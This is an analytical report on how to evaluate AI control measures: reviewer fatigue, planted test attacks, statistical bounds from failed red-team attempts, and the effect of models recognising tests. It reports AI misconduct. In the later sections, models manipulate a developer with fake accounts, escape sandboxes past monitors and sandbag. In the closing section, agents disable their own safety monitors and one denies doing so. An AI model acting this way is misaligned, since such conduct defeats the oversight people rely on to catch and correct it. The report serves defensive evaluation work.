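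In that experiment, people found one flaw that every AI auditor missed, and the AI auditors found several that no person noticed. Keeping both sets of findings is therefore safer than letting a person overrule the AI's. Even so, 13 of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any auditor, human or AI.

Fatigue adds to these errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that reviewers who no longer do the work themselves gradually lose the skill to judge it. Several people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less because the AI had been right so far. At three minutes a flag, the company's reviewers spend about five hours a day on a queue that is almost all harmless, which gives them the same reason to check less.

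A decline over a shift is not inevitable. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the loss of attention common in laboratory tasks may not occur in real breast screening, where readers know the consequences of a miss. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep up their own technical work. These precautions are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues base them on earlier research and don't measure how many errors they would prevent. The company could find out by comparing how many planted actions reviewers miss at the start and end of a shift.

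### Planted items and feedback

Many airports already plant test items. The Threat Image Projection system adds a picture of a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener who spots it that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted targets and 75.6% with them, a reduction in misses of about a quarter. False alarms did not rise significantly.

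However, when the researchers planted only one of the two letters, students improved only at finding that letter. Eye tracking showed that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, rather than inspecting more of the display. If this carries over to logs, a company that plants only stolen customer files won't make its reviewers any more likely to notice a harmful change to the monitor. It would need to plant many kinds of attack, and even then it couldn't expect planting to help reviewers notice a kind nobody had thought of.

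Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result. They compared planted targets with the double screening used in Australian clinics, keeping the workload the same. Seven pairs of observers searched for simulated tumours, and 44% of displays in the planted condition contained a target. Observers found more of the real targets than under double screening but also raised more false alarms, and they showed no convincing improvement in telling targets from non-targets. Planting may therefore do little more than make observers more willing to report a target. That could still be worthwhile for the company, since a false alarm wastes some minutes of work and a miss could mean losing its customer records.

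The company would have to keep planting actions, because the benefit of a short burst of frequent targets fades within a few dozen items. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one display in six was planted. Matching that proportion would mean adding about 20 planted actions a day to a queue of 101 flags, which would take an extra hour of work. Raising the proportion to 44% would take nearly 80 planted actions and four hours.

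Feedback reduces misses most when it makes harm seem more common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 290 people looked for abnormal cells in medical images, 20% of which contained one. Participants got feedback only on extra images that were mixed in. When 50% of these extra images were abnormal rather than 20%, people missed fewer abnormal cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

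Kunar and colleagues got a similar result by deception. They told participants, regardless of their actual performance, that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but again raised more false alarms. A company shouldn't lie to its reviewers about their performance, and it doesn't need to, because planted items let it give them accurate feedback. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, but asking participants to sign a pledge to do their best made no difference in the mammogram task. Money can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every find earned the same.

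Showing people their own mistakes may improve how they check. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing the results of their first three tasks and 51% afterwards. They made extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and participants remained just as confident when they were wrong.

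### Double review and smaller queues

If two reviewers each missed 30% of attacks independently, and either could stop an action, both would miss only 9%. An attack's chance of getting past the monitor and the reviewers would fall from 37% to 18%. But 18% is a best case, because reviewers who have the same training and see the same queue tend to miss the same things. Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether double reading of images reduces the low-prevalence effect.

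The company also has to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students missed 51% of abnormal cells when these made up 10% of the images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three voters is right with probability *p*, independently, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.4, it is 0.35. Letting any one reviewer stop an action avoids this problem but adds up the false alarms. Two reviewers who each reject 5% of harmless actions could together reject up to 10%.

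Asking reviewers for probabilities instead of a yes or no can work better than either rule. In the field experiment, the combined votes of nine people missed 28% of abnormal cells when a fifth of the feedback images were abnormal. Another group gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected using the images with known answers, raising the estimates if people had been too reluctant to call a cell abnormal. The miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. The company could correct its reviewers' probabilities in the same way, using planted actions as the cases with known answers. Nine opinions on each of 101 flags would cost too much, but the company could collect them for the few actions that would do the most damage.

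On long and complicated work, adding a second auditor helps, but most flaws still go unfound. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, combining two human audits raised the identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%, and combining all of a project's three to six audits raised it to 47.0%. The combined scores assume that somebody can pick the correct diagnosis out of several conflicting ones. This is doubtful, because the auditors had low confidence in many of their correct answers.

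A shorter queue gives overseers more time for each action and makes harmful actions a larger share of what they see. How short it can be depends on how well the system picks out the cases that need a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents on 750 audits of medical records. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% with human help, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and only 29.6% of the second's.

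For the coding agent, the company can shorten the queue by making the monitor more selective, as long as the monitor doesn't miss more attacks. The table assumes one harmful action in 10,000 and again leaves out the auditors.

| Harmful actions the monitor catches | Harmless actions it flags | Flags a day | Share of flags that are harmful | Attack gets through if reviewers miss 7% | Attack gets through if reviewers miss 30% |
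|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 101 | 0.9% | 16% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 11 | 8% | 16% | 37% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 11 | 7% | 35% | 51% |

The second monitor is better than the first because it catches as many attacks and leaves reviewers with about half an hour of work instead of five hours. But a company that only raises its existing monitor's threshold for flagging actions may end up with the third monitor. Even if the shorter queue cut the reviewers' miss rate from 30% to 7%, an attack's chance of getting through would fall only from 37% to 35%.

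## What a number of failed attacks proves

The company fixes the weaknesses that the four-week test exposed, and the red team then tries 300 new attacks. None ends in an undetected transfer. This result supports a claim of "below 1% in three months" only under conditions that a real deployment may not meet.

### The bound after no successes

If every attack has the same chance *q* of success, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

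(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 attacks, the bound is 1%. The four-week test had 60 attacks, so its bound would have been 4.9% even if every attack had failed. For more than about 30 attacks, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the bound.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to control evaluations, because a transfer that the scorers overlooked would count as a failed attack.

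*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that this kind of confidence is a property of the test. A system worse than the bound would pass at most 5% of the time, but that does not mean there is a 95% probability that *q* is below 1%. The clean run is overwhelming evidence against a success rate of 10%, which would produce 300 straight failures less than once in a trillion runs. It is much weaker evidence for 0.5% over 1%, since 300 straight failures are only 4.5 times as likely at 0.5%.

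A single success among the 300 attacks would raise the bound to 1.6%, and the company would need 473 attacks in total, with no other success, to bring it back to 1%. The company might prefer to fix the fault and restart the count from zero, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) point out in *Assurance 2.0* that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if earlier failures don't count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing.

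By that standard, the 11 undetected transfers in the four-week test still count, and the company needs about 1,800 attacks in all. The standard is too strict if the company has replaced the monitor and cut the agent's permissions. But then it needs separate evidence that the changes worked, and it should decide before the next test which repairs justify restarting the count.

### Repeated attempts on the same overseers

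The 300 attacks were also not independent. The company has 20 reviewers, so each faced about 15 attempts. A reviewer who sees through one false explanation will probably see through the next, and one who never checks network addresses will miss every attack that relies on them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this with the design effect, a standard adjustment for clustered data. If each reviewer faces *m* attempts, and the outcomes of two attempts on the same reviewer have a correlation of ρ, then *n* attempts are worth about

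*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 15 attempts each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 attempts are worth 300 / 3.8, or about 79, and the bound rises to nearly 4%.

Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula for the bound is only a rule of thumb. A fuller calculation, in which reviewers' susceptibility follows a beta distribution with the same correlation, gives about 2.2%. Both figures are well above 1%, and both depend on a correlation that the company has to guess, because a run with no successful attacks provides no information about it. If each reviewer either always gave in or never did, the 300 attempts would count as only 20, and the bound would be 14%.

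Spreading the attempts over more reviewers would provide more evidence. If the results of attempts on the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, three attempts on each of 100 reviewers would provide about as much evidence as 214 independent attempts. However, every attack still faces the same monitor, which will probably respond the same way to 30 versions of one trick.

### The average attack and the best one

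The bound of 1% applies to the average of the attacks the red team made, but a hostile agent will use whichever approach works best. Suppose the 300 attacks consisted of ten approaches, each tried 30 times. For one approach taken alone, 30 independent failures give a bound of 9.5%. If the company wants ten separate bounds that all hold together with 95% confidence, it can allow each a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. The bound on each approach, and so on the best of them, is then

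1 − 0.005^(1/30) = 16%.

This figure is cautious. When every attempt has failed, the upper bound on the success rate of the best approach alone is 9.5%, because an approach with a higher rate would fail 30 times in a row less than 5% of the time. Even by this easier standard, lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 failed attempts per approach, or 2,990 in all.

None of this arithmetic covers approaches the red team didn't try. More generally, Kaur notes that all the harm in deployment could come from a kind of input the test hardly touched, so a clean result can't show that this harm is limited unless something links the test to the deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability, while a defender has to guard against all of them.

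### From one attempt to a deployment

Even if *q* is 1% for every approach, the agent may try more than once during the three months the company's claim covers. At 1% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table gives the number of failed attacks the company would need to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of any success over the three months is at most 1%, if it can't limit the agent in any other way.

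| Attempts the agent makes in three months | Highest acceptable success rate per attempt | Independent failed attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,981 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,808 |

Researchers sometimes confuse success in a single attempt with success in at least one of many. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 chances to produce a harmful answer to each request, and the rival had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

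Chouldechova and colleagues also found that repeated attempts can become more likely to succeed even when the average success rate stays the same. When they made a model's answers more random, a single attempt still succeeded about 20% of the time over most of the range of randomness, but the chance that at least one of 49 attempts would succeed rose. More requests now had a small chance of working, where before they had almost none.

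Two sets of attacks can have the same average success rate but differ in how much repetition helps the attacker. In an extreme case, one attack in five always works and the others never do, so the average is 20% and repeating a randomly chosen attack doesn't help. If every attack instead works 20% of the time, the average is the same, but 49 repetitions of any attack will almost certainly succeed at least once. A company that compares only average success before and after changing its monitor could miss a shift between these cases.

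### What happens after an attempt is caught

The figure of 63% assumes that the agent can fail 99 times and carry on. Now suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 90% chance of leading the company to end the deployment, and that the remaining 9% fail unnoticed. An agent that keeps trying until one of the first two things happens succeeds with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) = 1.1%.

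The whole improvement comes from the company's response, since the agent is no less skilled than before and the monitor and reviewers are no better. In the next table, the chances per attempt stay the same and the company's response varies.

| Response to a caught attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Block it and let the agent continue, for 100 attempts in all | 63% |
| End the deployment at once | 1.1% |
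| Restart the same model each time, until the tenth catch | 10% |
| End the deployment, but only after 20 more attempts | 19% |

The security claim should therefore cover how the company responds to an alert. The company has to state who can end the deployment, how quickly this stops every copy of the agent, and what must happen before anyone restarts it. The red team should also test these steps, because a promise to shut the agent down does little good if the person on call treats the alert as a software fault.

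To catch an attempt, the company must recognise it as an attack as well as block it. In the four-week test, reviewers rejected 140 harmless actions, or five a day. If every rejection ended the deployment, the agent would seldom last a day. The company therefore has to investigate rejections and act only on those that look deliberate. If reviewers block an attack but everyone takes it for a bug, the agent can try again. The 90% in the calculation has to be the share of attempts that the company recognises as attacks, which may be much lower than the share it blocks.

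A strict response to failed attacks limits how many attempts an agent can make, but not how good they are. An agent that expects one mistake to end its deployment has a reason to wait for its best opportunity, so the company still needs the agent's best attack to have a low chance of success.

### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. Civil aviation requires some systems to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

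Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long period without failures proves about software. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier beliefs about it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The software therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failure. The observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running another billion without failure.

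On the same assumptions, the company would need 99 quarters (nearly 25 years) without an undetected transfer to be 99% confident that the next quarter would also have none. It couldn't collect this evidence by watching the deployment, because an undetected transfer would not appear in the record. For the stricter limit of one in a million per year on the theft of model weights, a red team would need about three million independent failed attacks, even if the agent attacked only once a year. At 60 attacks every four weeks, this would take more than 3,800 years.

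Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time had to grow almost twelvefold before fixing faults raised the average time between failures 3.6-fold. Frequent faults appear early, and rarer ones take longer and longer to find. The company should expect the same from successive rounds of attack and repair, and only an unusual attack may expose the last weaknesses.

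Faster computers have since made some tests much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They add that when tests are cheap, the main constraint becomes doubt about the test itself, such as whether it reliably distinguishes failures from successes. A company could run three million attacks on simulated reviewers in a few weeks, but its confidence would then depend on whether the simulations behave like its staff.

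### Combining tests with other grounds for confidence

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims a very low failure rate must have had strong grounds for believing in it before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such grounds with test results without overstating the grounds. The assessor specifies only as much prior belief as the other evidence justifies, and the calculation assumes the worst case for whatever the assessor leaves unspecified. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) sets out the basic version.

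For example, let θ be the company's confidence before the test that an attempt succeeds at most 0.1% of the time. In the worst case, the success rate is exactly 0.1% if this belief is right and just over 1% if it is wrong. After *n* independent failed attacks, the company's confidence that the rate is no higher than 1% should be at least

θ × 0.999^*n* / [θ × 0.999^*n* + (1 − θ) × 0.99^*n*].

After 300 failed attacks, an initial confidence of 10% rises to 63%, 50% rises to 94%, and 90% rises to 99%. Two companies with the same result can therefore end up with very different levels of confidence. The initial figure could come from the system's design. For example, if the agent's machines can reach only five approved addresses, and changing the list requires two people, the company has grounds for confidence that don't depend on the red team's skill.

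A development method's track record also provides limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has worked in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. They expect good methods and failure-free tests together to support somewhat stronger claims than either alone, but not claims that are several orders of magnitude stronger.

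A longer run of tests without a failure can even reduce confidence. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also allows for some chance that test results are positively correlated, tests without a failure raise confidence at first and then lower it. The longer the run, the more plausible it is that the tests are too easy or that the scorers are missing failures. A few isolated failures can remove this suspicion and let confidence keep rising. Similarly, a red team that gets through twice in 5,000 attacks has at least shown that its attacks can work and that the scorers can recognise a success.

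Assurance 2.0, which the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used, makes such doubts explicit in the argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's worked example, engineers infer a system's reliability from random tests. They claim that the system passed a number of tests and, separately, that this result supports a particular failure rate. They must also show that they could tell right results from wrong ones, followed a sound procedure, and tested the software actually in use. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

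The company would have to do the same for its 300 attacks, and small doubts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the whole fragment, because 95% confidence in each would give only 70% overall.

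### Does a strong red team need fewer attacks?

A red team could object that these calculations treat an expert's attack like a random test input. If four skilled people who know the monitor's code spend six weeks on an attack and fail, their failure should count for more than the failure of a copied prompt. Kaur's analysis supports this, provided the company knows how often the team would succeed against an insecure procedure.

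Let *q*₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against an insecure procedure, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably secure one. A failed campaign changes the odds that the procedure is insecure by a factor of

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

With *q*₁ = 90% and *q*₀ = 10%, the factor is one ninth. If the company initially thought the procedure was 50% likely to be insecure, one failed campaign would lower that probability to 10%, and a second, independent one would lower it to 1.2%. Kaur calculates that matching the evidence from one such campaign would take about 4,400 fixed test prompts, if the prompts had to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

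A high success rate against insecure procedures isn't enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence of security. If the team also beat 85% of acceptable procedures, a failed campaign would cut the odds that the procedure is insecure by only a third. The team has to be good at exploiting the weaknesses that matter, without relying on tricks that would work against any procedure.

To estimate *q*₁, the company needs what Kaur calls a positive control, a case where the right answer is known to be "insecure". It could secretly weaken copies of its procedure, for example by removing one of the monitor's checks, and count how many copies the red team defeats. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build comparable reference models but almost never publish success rates against them.

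A few controls leave *q*₁ uncertain. If the team defeats nine of ten weakened procedures, the 95% lower bound on *q*₁ is only 61%. At that value, with *q*₀ still at 10%, a failed campaign reduces the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of nine. The controls must also resemble the weaknesses the company is worried about, because a team that always notices a missing check may still overlook a reviewer who trusts the agent too much.

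The company also cannot count every step of a campaign as a separate attack. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on what the last one revealed, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start again without the first expert's notes. If the 300 attacks were one long campaign of this kind, the zero-success formula with *n* = 1 would give a bound of 95%, and the strength of the evidence would depend almost entirely on the estimates of *q*₁ and *q*₀.

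### The same statistics applied to a manipulation score

A manipulation score can be far more precise than any of these bounds. In Google DeepMind's finance experiments, 49% of participants strengthened their belief after talking to the model when it was instructed to manipulate them, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Four times as many participants would halve that margin.

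But the extra participants would only make the estimate of the same average more precise. The company needs to know how likely the agent is to get data past the whole procedure if it repeats its best approach until someone stops it. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make that comparison valid.

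A precise average also doesn't show how far the most susceptible reviewer might move. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people moved 15.3 points on average without warnings, with a standard deviation of 25. If movements were normally distributed, the person who moved furthest in a typical group of 20 would move about 62 points.

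## Whether the test matches the real attacker and the real deployment

The bounds from failed attacks describe the attacker and the procedure in the test. They apply to the company's coding agent only if the red team attacked at least as well as the agent could and the company still uses the procedure that the red team attacked.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a manipulation test may deliberately underperform, however good the elicitation is, and its low score will then look the same as that of a model that lacks the skill.

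Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

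A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can correct the scores for test awareness without that information.

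Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reason a lot about what a test is looking for. OpenAI was somewhat surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in real use.

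A model might behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026. The developer had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the evaluation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

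Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation. This is sensible advice for the company, because an agent that mistakes a real test developer for a simulated one could make the same mistake about a real reviewer. Good behaviour is much less informative when the model suspects it is being tested.

Newer Claude models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of tests. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty a year earlier. Its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that extra training cut the rate at which the o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might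 have affected the result.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. But it acknowledged that the model's tendency to suspect it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Besides its own tests, Anthropic relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings.

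Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers Mythos 5 and other models, gives the argument behind such a rating. It combines the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an inability argument. It also claims that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, which is a trustworthiness argument. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist.

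Anthropic therefore relies more on trustworthiness than on control for the kind of attacker that a control evaluation assumes, although test awareness is a bigger problem for evidence of trustworthiness. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger covert capabilities. In September, Anthropic said it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

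Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, argues that an audit is unlikely to expose a misaligned model if models often notice audits and can hide their misalignment when they do. In that case, a misaligned model would be almost as likely to pass an audit as a benign one. Redwood suggests measuring how well models can evade audits and using the result to decide how much to trust an audit's findings.

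### Effort in a control evaluation

Whether the model recognizes that it is being tested matters less in a control evaluation, because the red team tells the model to attack and chooses the target, the time and the method. But the model can still refuse, give up at the first obstacle or attack carelessly, and the evaluation then counts its weak attempt as a success for the procedure.

AISI's tests show how much the counting of refusals can affect a result. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, 凤凰网科技 reports. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. If AISI had counted those refusals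 as failed attacks, the success rate would have been 16%, and the monitor would have seemed to do almost as well against Mythos 5.2 as against earlier models.

The same correction would weaken the company's result. If 64% of its 300 failed attacks were refusals, only 108 would be real attempts, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate would rise from 1% to 2.7%. Testers can easily find and remove refusals, but an attack that the model botched on purpose is harder to identify because it looks like a genuine failure.

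A model's attacks can also be weak because the red team prepared it poorly. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, describes another AISI study in which a retired OpenAI monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions under standard attacks but up to 23% after researchers optimised the attacks. Kaur's positive controls would expose this problem too, because weak attacks would also fail against deliberately weakened copies of the procedure.

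Testers can also look for signs of sandbagging (strategic underperformance) in a model's written reasoning. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes using an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to help determine that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about whether the results might be misleading.

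This check works only if the model writes down what it is doing. GPT-6 Astra has solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. A model could therefore sandbag on a short task without leaving a trace, but would find it harder on a long one. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

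A model can become better behaved and harder to control at the same time. OpenAI found that, when instructed to, Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Astra would therefore do better on a test of its inclination to misbehave, but a control argument that depends on reading its reasoning would be weaker than before.

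### When people can stand in for the model

People can play the attacker in place of the model, which might hold back. They are a good substitute as long as they are at least as capable as the model at every part of the attack.

In 2026, a METR researcher acted in place of an AI model and spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher got past existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas Anthropic can read what its agents write as they plan. METR concluded that monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attack almost immediately, and that current models would therefore find such an attack very hard.

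In this respect, the researcher was a stronger attacker than the models of the time. A procedure that withstood the researcher would probably withstand a model that had to plan in writing. The researcher's advantage shrinks as models learn to do more without writing, although solving a mathematics problem without written steps differs from planning how to deceive a reviewer.

Models already have advantages that a small human team cannot imitate. Four people can't act like the roughly 700 agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, or remember every comment that each reviewer has made in three months. A red team that uses a model from a few months ago may also miss attacks that the new one would find. Help Net Security reports that one in six of the confirmed software bugs that Mythos 5.2 found for an unnamed security firm had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. Mozilla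 said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released about ten weeks earlier.

The company could test whether its agent has become better than the red team at finding attacks by giving both the same weakened copies of the procedure. If the agent finds an attack that the people missed, people alone are no longer an adequate substitute for it, and the company has to add AI models to the red team. Sandbagging then becomes a problem again, because an untrusted model could withhold its best attack. Using people and models from several developers would help, since one may find an attack that another withholds.

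OpenAI already gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for ways its models might misbehave. The auditors can change the task, watch the model's response and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI wants to make this kind of testing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

### Changes that end a result

The same model can behave very differently in different setups, so a test result from one can be badly wrong for another. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure was more than 100 times lower in the setup used for ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

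The company should decide before deployment which changes will require a new test and how much of the old one to repeat.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may attack better or hide more | Repeat elicitation and the full control evaluation |
| New permission or tool | It opens routes that the red team never tried | Attack the new routes |
| Heavier workload | Reviewers have less time for each action | Plant attacks at the new workload |
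| Staff turnover | New reviewers may be easier to influence | Plant attacks in the new reviewers' queues |
| Change to the monitor | It may flag different actions | Replay old attacks, then try new ones |
| Monitor switched off | The tested procedure is no longer running | Pause the agent and audit everything it did in the gap |

Small changes can add up without anyone noticing. If the number of flags grows by 4% a week, no single week looks unusual, but after 13 weeks the queue is 67% longer than when the red team tested it. The company should therefore compare each week's workload with the workload in the test, rather than with the previous week's. It might repeat part of the test whenever the queue is 25% longer than it was in the test, or when a quarter of the reviewers have joined since the test.

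New models are the biggest practical problem because they arrive so quickly, and results can differ widely between versions. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and METR states that it does not apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI also acknowledges that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

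In the earlier example, the red team needed six weeks to prepare and four to attack. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 came out about ten weeks apart, so a company that adopted every new version at once would finish each full test just as the next model came out. It also can't count on outsiders to have tested the model first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

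The company could skip some versions, or start each new model with few permissions and add more as evidence comes in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for this kind of staged deployment, with live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring that use.

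### Agents without monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes both cases. On 3 October, an agent told not to send messages in the workplace chat app also switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

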